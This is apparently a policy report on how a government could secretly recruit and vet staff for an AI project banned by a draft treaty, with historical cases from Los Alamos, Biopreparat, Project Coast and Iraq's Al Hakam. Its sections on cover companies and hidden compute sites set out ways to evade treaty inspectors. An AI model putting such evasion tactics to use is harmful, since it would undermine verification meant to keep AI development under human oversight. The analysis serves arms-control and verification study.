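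Zegart and Johnston also dispute that the staff were inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model. But the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249, and citations are a poor measure of whether someone could build a large model when DeepSeek hired them. Some of the citations were for DeepSeek's own papers. The median had risen to 681 by the time of the follow-up, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's work.

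The data may also mix up people who share a name. It links DeepSeek authors to Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely employers of language-model engineers. Errors like these would make the staff look more experienced and more international than they are.

Even so, the young-graduate view is still fairly plausible, provided that somebody experienced is there to teach. DeepSeek listed 105 people solely under research and engineering in May 2024 and 465 by September 2026, so it can evidently absorb newcomers fast. It also kept a stable core group. The Hoover Institution counts 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers.

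DeepSeek, however, hired and taught openly, and its fame presumably brought it applicants. A covert project would have to select students without telling them what for, then use scarce chips to let them practise. The draft agreement would make this harder over time, because it forbids doing, teaching, supervising or publishing restricted research. Universities and companies would stop producing people with recent frontier experience, and a state that started late would depend on teachers who had learned the work before the ban.

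## Recruiting without public hiring

A government that cannot advertise jobs can recruit through senior scientists' contacts, search registers and reassign conscripts. A ruthless state can also order graduates, prisoners or captured foreigners to do the work. Between them, the American and Soviet atomic bomb programmes used all of these methods. More recently, a secret Chinese project to build chip-making machines has hired a foreign company's former engineers.

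### Asking people one knows

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, recruited many of its first scientists in person. In January 1943 he reported that only one of the men he had approached, Robert Bacher of Cornell, had agreed to come, according to the Nuclear Museum. Isidor Rabi preferred to stay at MIT's Radiation Laboratory and helped only as a consultant. Oppenheimer kept touring the country to recruit until March, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists nine universities whose people then began to arrive.

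The army had made recruiting harder for Oppenheimer by planning to turn the scientists into officers. He recalled, in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, that the idea of uniforms was "completely unwelcome". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and James Conant, President Roosevelt's science adviser, therefore signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher joined, but Atomic Archive says he promised to resign if that changed. A few sought-after scientists could evidently bargain with the army, even during the war.

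Recruiters varied widely in how much they told candidates. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Princeton, told Richard Feynman the whole secret at once, although he wasn't supposed to tell anyone. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says Wilson expected him to join as soon as he knew. Feynman refused, promised to keep quiet and went back to his thesis, but about three minutes later he began to worry that Hitler might get the bomb first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was working on the project. Early in 1943 the government dropped the Princeton team's method of separating uranium, and Oppenheimer invited the whole team to Los Alamos, as the National Park Service notes.

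The chemist Glenn Seaborg told candidates little more than that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain it once they came. He recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* that this "almost always brought them". Richard Baker, a 25-year-old chemist, heard only that the project was vital to defence and technically challenging. Oppenheimer showed him a postcard of a pond with mountains behind it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Secrecy*.

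Wilson's approach let the candidate make an informed choice, but if the candidate had firmly refused, an outsider would have known everything. Seaborg's approach was safer but depended on his reputation. Most of these stories come from people who said yes, so they probably make both methods look more reliable than they were.

Personal approaches were the only American recruiting channel that found the scientific leaders, but they took months of Oppenheimer's time and missed capable people whom nobody in his circle knew. They also favoured the recruiter's own students. Oppenheimer's student Robert Christy said he would have followed him "to the ends of the earth".

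### Registers and the draft

Roy Glauber, an 18-year-old physics student at Harvard, was too young to be recruited through personal contacts. In the autumn of 1943 he sent a postcard to the National Roster of Scientific Personnel, a government register of people with technical training. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Roy Glauber's Interview (2013)*, the Roster sent him a questionnaire about his courses. Some weeks later M.H. Trytten, who recruited junior scientists from universities, stopped him at Harvard, led him into a room with the shades drawn, and asked whether he would like to do very important work somewhere out west. Trytten had him fill in a security questionnaire on the spot but would not say what the work was.

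Glauber tried to guess what the project was for. News about nuclear fission had disappeared from the papers, and Harvard's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, was gone too. Harvard Gazette's *Reflections on a nuclear mission* (2013) says that men in the uniforms of a St. Louis medical depot had taken it apart. He concluded that the project was trying to start a nuclear chain reaction. The day after he reached Los Alamos, Bacher told him that physicists had already done that in 1942 and that the laboratory was now building a bomb. Glauber needed some weeks to get used to the idea.

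The project may not have found him through the Roster alone. Kenneth Bainbridge, a Harvard physicist already at Los Alamos, insisted that he had asked his old department to release anyone with suitable training.

The army could find young scientists among the people it was already drafting. In May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment for soldiers with technical skills. Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* says the detachment found recruits through the Roster, universities and the army's own training courses. According to the Nuclear Museum, 9 of 30 mechanical engineers who graduated from one such course at the University of Maryland went to the Manhattan Project.

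Accounts of the detachment's size conflict. Seidel counts 1,823 men at Los Alamos by 1945, while the Nuclear Museum gives the same number for the whole Manhattan Project. *SED Alumni*, an abstract for a physics conference, says the Los Alamos group never exceeded a few hundred. The Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* gives the most plausible figures, over 3,000 men in all and 1,800 at Los Alamos. These fit the Manhattan District's official personnel history, which reports that the project had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for military posts by the time of Hiroshima.

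The register and the draft therefore supplied far more people than Oppenheimer's recruiting trips, but mostly junior ones. Only about 29% of the detachment had college degrees. Senior scientists were harder to recruit this way because a list of courses didn't show who had good judgement, and draft boards couldn't conscript a distinguished physicist of fifty. Some of the young men turned out to be exceptional. Glauber later won a Nobel Prize, as did Val Fitch, who came to Los Alamos as a soldier in the detachment.

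Many soldiers started work without knowing its purpose. One group ran calculations on punched-card machines, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman persuaded Oppenheimer to get permission for a lecture explaining the project to them. By his account, the men then worked nights, improved the method and invented several of the programs themselves.

Drafting people in secret also created a lot of paperwork. Seidel says the project processed more than 60,000 requests to defer its civilian staff from conscription, often without being able to tell local draft boards why it needed them. In October 1944 officials discovered that a routine army roster printed code numbers for the soldiers' specialties. The Manhattan District treated this as a security breach and moved the records to a unit in Washington that handled classified organisations.

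### Placement and force in the Soviet Union

The Soviet state could assign people to its atomic project without competing for them. University graduates had to take the jobs that placement commissions gave them, and after the war they normally had to stay for three years. The state also trained engineers and physicists specifically for the project, in a faculty that the Moscow Mechanical Institute opened in 1945. A graduate could receive a posting to an organisation with a meaningless name and learn what it did only on arrival.

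Placement steadily brought in young specialists for ordinary salaries, but it could not produce experienced scientists quickly, so the state also assigned established groups to the work. Andrei Sakharov, later the most famous designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he had turned down invitations to join the weapons work in 1946 and 1947. In 1948 the government ordered his supervisor, Igor Tamm, to form a team for it and put Sakharov on the list without asking him. He still worked hard, because he believed that the Soviet Union needed the bomb to balance America's.

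Some specialists worked as prisoners. From the late 1930s the Soviet secret police ran design bureaus, known as sharashkas, in which jailed engineers developed weapons in return for better food and the hope of release. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber in one of them. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked under Tupolev there after months in a labour camp, where he nearly died. The atomic project also used prisoners, including the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who studied the effects of radiation at a closed laboratory in the Urals.

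Prison design bureaus produced useful work, and their inmates generally knew what they were designing. But the police had taken many of them from productive jobs, and their arrests frightened the colleagues who remained. Deliberately poor work would probably be harder to detect among forced AI researchers than among aircraft designers, because so many honest experiments in training models fail.

The Soviet Union also brought in Germans. Manfred von Ardenne, Gustav Hertz and other physicists went in 1945 to work on separating uranium isotopes, under varying degrees of pressure. In October 1946, Soviet troops put more than 2,000 other German specialists and their families on trains east in a single operation. The Germans brought knowledge the Soviet Union lacked, but it soon became outdated. The Soviets also kept most of the rocket engineers away from their main design teams. Most of the Germans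 returned home during the 1950s, and British and American intelligence officers were waiting there to question them.

### China's secret lithography project

The closest recent case to AI is in chipmaking. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese government project in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of a machine that prints circuits on advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, with the help of former engineers from the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML sells these machines, and none has ever gone to a customer in China. Daily Sabah carried the investigation as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

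The project's best targets were recently retired engineers born in China, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties to protect. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues, who were also using aliases. The false names were supposed to hide recruits' identities from other workers, but they couldn't hide them from people who had worked with them for years.

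Reuters does not give the size of that veteran's bonus. It reports that bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) in a wider drive, launched in 2019, to recruit chip experts working abroad. The drive also offered subsidies for buying a home, and two people told Reuters that some recruits who had taken foreign citizenship received Chinese passports. Parts of the effort recruited publicly. In March 2025, a state optics institute in Changchun, which contributed to the prototype, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

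The veterans worked with around 100 recent graduates, who take apart and copy components while a camera films each desk. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and has sent its own employees to sites around the country. It keeps the teams apart, and few people inside the company know how far the work extends.

Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. But the method reached few people outside the Chinese diaspora, and it carried legal risks. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in damages from a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. The prototype produces the right kind of light but had made no working chips by December 2025, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

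Most of this account comes from two anonymous sources, although another person confirmed the false identity cards. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) repeats the Reuters findings without independently confirming them. If the account is right, the project hid its prototype for less than a year after completing it.

### Which channels suit AI

A covert AI project could start by recruiting quietly through a few laboratory heads, who know which researchers are good and whose former students would take their recommendations seriously. But everyone who refused would know that someone was hiring. The illustrative project of 200 people needs 140 researchers and engineers. If one candidate in three accepted (an invented figure), it would have to approach 420 people, and 280 would refuse. The project of 1,000 people needs 450, so it would have to approach 1,350, more than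 twice the number of names on the DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 contributor lists combined.

A vague offer would protect the secret less well than it did in 1943. Glauber had followed the news about fission and still guessed wrong about the project. An AI researcher who hears of an unnamed employer with thousands of chips would probably work out what it is building.

Secondment, in which a company lends its employees to the project, avoids much of this. The employer already knows their abilities, and they can keep their job titles and public profiles. Huawei's role in the lithography effort shows that a large company can supply people this way. The Manhattan Project borrowed electricians from other employers for ninety days at a time, and the War Manpower Commission forced companies to release machinists and toolmakers even when the companies protested that their own war work was urgent.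 A modern company would lose some of its best staff and have to explain to their colleagues why they had left their usual work. The state would also not reach academics or anyone at a company it could not trust.

Taking over a whole laboratory would bring in a team that already knows how to work together. DeepSeek alone has enough researchers and engineers for the 1,000-person project. But everyone at the laboratory would have to accept the new purpose or leave, and the state couldn't choose who hears about it. A company that suddenly stopped releasing models would also attract attention, so some of the staff would have to continue its ordinary business.

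The most plausible arrangement is probably that a few company heads agree to cooperate and then lend selected teams. The Princeton group that moved to Los Alamos is a small precedent. A state with large and obedient technology companies could do this much more easily than one whose companies might go to court. The project would also hire newcomers through a civilian front and drop some of them after background checks.

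### How AI researchers differ from wartime physicists

The Manhattan Project recruited during a declared war against an enemy that many of its scientists had fled. Fear of a German bomb changed Feynman's mind in minutes. That fear also kept people on the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, asked to leave Los Alamos after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. A government breaking an AI agreement in peacetime would have to convince its recruits that a rival was cheating too, and keep them convinced. It would also lack the draft, which made Los Alamos more attractive to young men who might otherwise be sent to the front.

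Wartime physicists had fewer other employers than AI researchers do, and many of those were also war projects. Even so, according to the Manhattan District's history, many scientists demanded more money than officials thought justified, and the project paid because it could not succeed without them. AI researchers have better-paid alternatives. A $700,000 signing bonus is less than half of what top industry scientists earn each year above comparable academics. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

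Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, replied that only small groups working directly with the most advanced models would need such isolation. But he was talking about protecting a model from theft. A project that hides its existence could be exposed by anyone who knows about it, including people with no access to the model.

The workforce is also more international, and many researchers come from states that would be spying on one another. An American project would have to investigate or turn away many candidates from China, and a Chinese project could try to recruit them, as the lithography project did. But few of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed had returned to China, even when they could do so openly and publish under their own names.

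## Civilian cover organisations that hire openly

A civilian front lets a state recruit openly for secret work. It advertises real jobs in a real line of business, such as pharmaceuticals, so candidates can apply for a job or turn one down without learning anything secret. Managers then watch the new staff at work and gradually tell more to those who seem able and loyal.

If one candidate in three accepts, as assumed earlier, recruiting 450 researchers and engineers by private approach leaves 900 people who refused and know that someone is hiring for secret work. Suppose instead that a front hires all 450 through ordinary advertisements, and only 90 of them need to know the real purpose. Its managers would have to approach 270 of their own employees, of whom 180 would refuse. Those 180 would still know too much, but they would have signed secrecy pledges and would depend on the front for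 their salaries.

### Biopreparat

The largest organisation known to have worked this way was Biopreparat, which hid Soviet biological weapons research behind civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Much of what outsiders know about its hiring comes from *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the story of Ken Alibek, an army doctor who joined in 1975, became first deputy chief in 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. The main scholarly check on his account comes from Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists with Milton Leitenberg. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) warns that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the country's leaders made decisions about the weapons. Alibek's account is therefore more reliable on his own recruitment than on Soviet war plans.

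Biopreparat broke an international agreement from the start. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict had ordered Biopreparat's creation in 1971. Alibek dates its founding to 1973, after a secret decree by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which would have given the new institutes a respectable reason to exist.

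Biologists had their own reasons to want the programme. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had all but destroyed Soviet genetics, and the country was far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded Brezhnev and the military that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the Party leadership would pay for ten medicines but that one weapon would get full support, though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is accurate. Because Ovchinnikov succeeded, a young molecular biologist could find modern equipment and interesting problems at Biopreparat, and probably at few other places in the country.

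The civilian business was partly real. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production facilities, a dozen of them major complexes, where about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures or antidotes. Antidotes have military uses too, so the purely civilian share was probably much smaller, perhaps 15%, but it was enough to give the buildings a civilian purpose. The plant at Omutninsk, where Alibek started, officially made pesticides and other farm chemicals. More than ten thousand people lived and worked in the complex, schoolchildren played there, and the guards at the gate never wore uniforms.

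The weapons work was easy to disguise because bacteria grow the same way whatever people intend to do with them. When Alibek and a colleague set up a laboratory at another site, in Berdsk, Siberia, they unpacked standard equipment, most of it from the United States and Britain.

### Counting the staff

Estimates of the workforce range from 25,000 to more than 60,000.

| Estimate | Who is included | Source |
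|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 32,000 | A network of 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories and institutes | Federation of American Scientists |
| About 10,000 more | Defence Ministry weapons laboratories | Federation of American Scientists |
| Over 40,000, including 9,000 scientists | At least 47 laboratories and test sites | Other estimates quoted by the Federation of American Scientists |
| About 30,000 | Biopreparat alone in the late 1980s | Alibek and Handelman |
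| Over 60,000 | All research, testing, production and equipment design in the late 1980s | Alibek and Handelman |

The estimates probably differ mostly because they count different people. The first two rows add up to between 35,000 and 42,000, which fits the third. Alibek's larger total includes equipment design, and presumably also the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences, which all contributed. He was in a good position to know the size of Biopreparat, but his figure for the whole programme is less certain because scientists in one Soviet ministry hardly ever knew what the others were doing (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*).

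Far fewer people knew the work's overall purpose. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 9,000 scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared for the offensive programme.

### What new scientists heard

Soviet officials called a cover story a legend, and Biopreparat had two. The "open legend" was that an institute did ordinary civilian science, which could explain its laboratories but not its locked doors. The "closed legend" could explain the locked doors by admitting that the institute did secret military work, but claiming that it was only to defend the country against germ warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, and the Soviet Union had a real defensive programme, Problem 5. If a local official asked what an institute was doing, Zilinskas explains, he would hear that the work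 was defensive and therefore secret.

Serguei Popov, a chemist who worked at Vector from 1976, described the levels of access in a 2000 interview that the blogger jbmoore61 (2008) reposted as *Interview with Serguei Popov*. People at the first level heard the open legend, and those at the second heard the closed legend. Scientists at the third level, including Popov, learned the true purpose of some programmes. Documents at the fourth level explained how the programmes fitted together. Popov read such documents only once, and he believed that the government kept a fuller account.

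Popov got his job through Lev Sandakhchiev, an acquaintance who taught Popov's wife and later ran Vector. Sandakhchiev very much wanted him to join. Popov knew nothing about the weapons plans. He spent his first years making artificial genes, which he found exciting, and soon had a department of 50 or 60 people. Nobody told him outright what the institute was for. He recalled that people became involved "step by step", signing papers as they went, until there was no way back.

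Alibek's recruitment was more official. In April 1975 a colonel from Biopreparat's personnel department came to his medical institute in Tomsk to interview students who had specialised in infectious diseases. The colonel said that he worked for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers and that the job had something to do with "biological defense". He gave Alibek some forms to fill in and told him not to mention the conversation even to his parents. The interview took less than ten minutes. Alibek assumed that the man was hiding something, but he was 25 and too flattered to care. At graduation he and four classmates learned that they would be working for the Council of Ministers, which he took to mean Moscow. His letter of assignment gave only a post office box, which turned out to be in Omutninsk.

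The recruits underwent background checks and signed a pledge of secrecy when they arrived. A KGB officer then met each of them alone. He told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but that "the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it too. The meeting lasted five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

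The new arrivals practised on harmless bacteria for months. Some were proud of the work and others were disgusted by it. Alibek's friend Vladimir Rumyantsev asked how doctors could do such a thing. About four months into the training, Alibek persuaded his father, a wounded war veteran, to ask the defence minister to have his son transferred. The minister replied that the country couldn't spare him. Alibek was disappointed, then rather proud, and nobody in his group left.

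These accounts differ on how much newcomers knew. Zilinskas concludes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians were unaware of the ultimate purpose of their work, whereas Alibek heard about the treaty in his first days, most likely because he was an army officer whom Biopreparat meant to train for weapons production. Civilian scientists have generally said that nobody told them about the treaty. According to Alibek, the workers who ran the pesticide vats at Omutninsk didn't know why the young officers were there.

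Some of the ignorance was probably convenient. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former employees also have a reason to play down what they knew. Many people at a place like Vector probably suspected much more than they were cleared to know.

### The claim that the Americans were doing it too

Every former scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had had to attend KGB briefings. The officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969. Soviet officials visited its former laboratories in August 1972, while the Americans were converting them for cancer research, but didn't seem impressed. Soviet scientists heard that the work had moved to universities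 and private companies, a claim that was hard to disprove without access to foreign intelligence.

Some scientists thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Popov said he did not doubt them at first, because the United States was a big country with excellent scientists. He began to suspect the truth in 1979 on a visit to England, his only foreign trip before he left for good in 1992.

American intelligence may have helped to make the claim believable. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, suggest that false American stories about a continuing secret programme encouraged the Soviets to make more anthrax. This remains a guess, because available Politburo papers contain no sign that Soviet leaders acted on those stories. Either way, the briefings worked on many recruits because their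 schooling had already taught them that the enemy acted in bad faith.

Biopreparat's cover hid the size of the weapons programme better than its existence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* concluded in the 1980s that the Soviets were developing and producing biological agents. But a British intelligence officer told PBS that the West knew only the outline of the programme and lacked detail about the weapons. When Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Biopreparat gave itself away by employing thousands of biologists, which looked normal for biology institutes.

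### Smaller fronts in South Africa and Iraq

South Africa began Project Coast, a chemical and biological weapons programme, in 1981. The official justification was that its troops in Angola might face Soviet chemical weapons. Wouter Basson, an army doctor who had treated the prime minister, led the programme. The military set up private companies to do the work, including Delta G Scientific for chemicals and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology. A company could pay more than a university, buy equipment abroad despite sanctions, and attract scientists who would not have joined the army. Basson recruited the veterinarian Daan Goosen to run Roodeplaat, and Goosen brought in other scientists from universities and research institutes.

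Roodeplaat also did commercial testing, so its staff had ordinary projects to talk about. Some of the staff were preparing poisons for assassinations. Several described this work in 1998 to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating apartheid-era crimes.

Project Coast's front companies lasted roughly as long as its weapons work, and their finances did much to expose them. The companies let the project offer plausible jobs, but they also had shareholders and auditable accounts. In the early 1990s the state sold them off, some of their managers made large profits, and government investigators began to ask where public funds had gone. American and British diplomats confronted President de Klerk about the programme in 1994. Police arrested Basson in 1997 for allegedly selling ecstasy, and then found trunks full of project documents. A court acquitted him of all charges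 in 2002.

Iraq used a cover for a different purpose, to mislead weapons inspectors about Al Hakam, a remote plant southwest of Baghdad. It built the plant in 1988 to make biological weapons and produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin there. When United Nations inspectors arrived after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi officials told them that Al Hakam made protein for animal feed, and later that it also made a biological pesticide.

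Al Hakam's cover as an animal feed plant did not help Iraq recruit researchers. Iraq had already assembled a small weapons team under Rihab Taha, a microbiologist with a British doctorate, and the cover gave the same people new job descriptions. This made the staff a liability, because inspectors already knew Taha from Iraq's admission in 1991 that it had done military research on germs. The isolated, heavily protected site also didn't look much like a feed plant.

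Inspectors still took about four years to disprove Iraq's cover story. They learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the powdered food that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq claimed that its hospitals needed it, but hospitals use small amounts in small packages, and much of this had come in large drums. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at the Al Hakam plant. It admitted filling weapons with them only after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected in August. Inspectors supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

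### AI companies as cover

A commercial AI laboratory would be a more natural cover for a secret AI project than a drug company was for a biological weapons programme. Biopreparat eventually needed things that no vaccine maker has, such as machines for filling bomblets and an island for testing them on monkeys. Building a forbidden model takes the same engineers, chips and data as building a permitted one, so the job advertisements could be truthful about the skills required.

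A company would also provide cover for several things that might otherwise give a project away. It would look normal for an AI company to pay a researcher $1.5 million a year, use a great deal of electricity, stay silent about its models and employ researchers with short publication lists. Managers could also use a ready-made closed legend, telling staff that they were building a dangerous model to learn how to defend against it, which is close to what some honest safety researchers do.

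An agreement would put auditors in well-known AI companies before anywhere else, which could make them poor covers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors monitor every large cluster of chips. Biopreparat's long survival is poor evidence that an AI company could fool such inspectors, because the Biological Weapons Convention had none. Iraq's Al Hakam plant is a better comparison, and it suggests that inspectors can expose a cover, but perhaps slowly. AI inspectors should be faster if they have the access that the draft promises, because they could monitor the chips while they ran, whereas Iraq had finished its production before inspectors arrived.

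This reply is convincing about chips but less so about people. A state could use a declared company to hire and train engineers on permitted work, then lend some of them to a hidden site. The company's computing records would show no violation, because the forbidden training runs would happen at the hidden site. Auditors would have to check where the employees were as well as how the chips were used. The state would also have to find enough hidden chips, and a cover company wouldn't help much with that if all its own chips were under inspection.

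The other reply is that AI staff can tell what they are training, which is almost certainly true of the people closest to the work. A common rule of thumb puts the computation in a training run at six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An engineer who knew those two numbers could work out in a minute that the run broke the draft's limit. The people operating the cluster could make a similar estimate from the number of chips and how long they had run.

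Data engineers and the experts who write practice problems might know neither number. They could do useful work for years under an innocent explanation, as the pesticide workers at Omutninsk did. Vector kept its full secret to less than 1% of its staff, but a covert AI project probably couldn't. The model's designers, the infrastructure team and the people who test the results would all have to know roughly how powerful the model was. In the illustrative project of 1,000 people, that could easily be a couple of hundred.

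Researchers who know what a model is might still not know whether it is illegal. Managers could say that the government had negotiated a secret exemption, or that a rival had cheated first and the agreement had already collapsed. Alibek accepted the second kind of story in five minutes. AI researchers would be harder to persuade if they could read foreign news and talk to friends abroad, since a single trip to England made Popov suspicious. Under the draft's rules, staff on a large permitted run would also expect to see inspectors on site, so the absence of inspectors would be a clue.

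A front would also need a way to keep staff after telling them its real purpose. Soviet graduates owed the state three years of work, and Alibek could not get out even with his father's help, but engineers in a free labour market could resign as soon as they disliked what they heard. If the front revealed its purpose in stages, some would probably leave at each stage, and later leavers would know more about the project.

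## Security vetting and nationality rules

In the United States, vetting for a Top Secret clearance takes about five to eight months, and normally only citizens qualify. A citizens-only rule would probably exclude between a third and two-thirds of a typical American AI research team. The same rule in China would exclude almost nobody from its leading laboratories.

### How an American clearance works

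To apply for a security clearance, a candidate needs a federal agency or approved contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record.

Many people start work before their vetting is finished. An agency can make a preliminary decision from a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of people in federal vetting don't have to wait for the final decision before starting. That figure is based on incomplete data from agencies and includes jobs that involve no secrets, so the share is probably lower for Top Secret work.

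In the full investigation, officials search criminal and financial records and may interview friends, acquaintances and family. These interviews are awkward for a covert project because a candidate's former colleagues learn from them that the candidate is being considered for sensitive work.

Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. It is a poor way to find spies when they are rare. The US National Research Council illustrated this in 2003 with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. A project already short of researchers would struggle if it turned away 16% of them by mistake.

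Officials then decide the case, a step called adjudication, by weighing the findings against written guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. Having parents in China doesn't automatically disqualify a citizen, but it does require an explanation. Automated record checks continue for as long as someone holds a clearance, and they have largely replaced reinvestigating everyone every few years.

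### How long it takes

Official figures vary with the people they cover and with whether they include the slowest cases.

| Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Defence contractors, average of all cases, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Government target | 75 days | 40 days |

The government-wide figures and targets come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which groups jobs requiring each clearance with other jobs of similar risk. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reported the contractor figures. Of the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, opening the case took 20, investigating took 97 and deciding whether to grant the clearance took 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore address less than half of the delay.

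GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew longer between 2022 and 2025. The government-wide wait has since fallen from 205 days to 148 in one quarter. But the number of unfinished cases at the main investigating agency rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, so the improvement may not last.

A government could vet candidates for its own secret project first, and 1,000 candidates would add less than 1% to those 152,000 cases. Without priority, a researcher might spend 243 days waiting in an unrelated job. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability halves in about 230 days, so the field would be noticeably different when the researcher returned to it.

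### What AI companies do

AI companies check their staff too, but without the government's databases or legal powers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of these checks. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic says it vets personnel strictly and that people using false identities have repeatedly applied to work there. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI officer runs its corporate security.

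AI and chip companies now pay most counter-intelligence specialists $200,000 to $500,000 a year, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. That is well above public-sector pay, so a government project would have to compete for vetting officers as well as researchers.

California law limits how secretly a company can investigate an applicant. An employer that buys a background report from an outside investigator has to describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counter-intelligence assessment to its subject. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and send the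 company only a recommendation.

Company security still has gaps. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that former employees weren't surprised. They said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

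### What a citizens-only rule would leave

A 1995 executive order restricts American security clearances to citizens. Naturalised citizens qualify, but permanent residents don't. The main exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen with rare skills see specified information up to the Secret level.

There seems to be no published count of non-citizens at American frontier laboratories, so the effect of the rule has to be estimated from where researchers were born or educated. In the newest study, The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS 2025, about 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree. The other 65% or so took theirs abroad or have none on record. An older estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Just Security, is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or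 foreign-educated. *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that a senior researcher at one leading laboratory put the foreign-born share there at "well over 50%".

None of these figures measures citizenship. Some of the foreign-born have naturalised, and some people with American first degrees came as foreign students. The table shows a team of 1,000 researchers, on the assumption that everyone outside the foreign group is a citizen.

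| Foreign group who have become citizens | Citizens left, if 65% are foreign | Citizens left, if 70% are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 300 |
| A quarter | about 510 | 475 |
| Half | 675 | 650 |

The middle row is perhaps the best guess. Naturalisation normally takes five years after a green card, and people born in China or India often wait years for the card. But Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) showed that most of these researchers stay for years.

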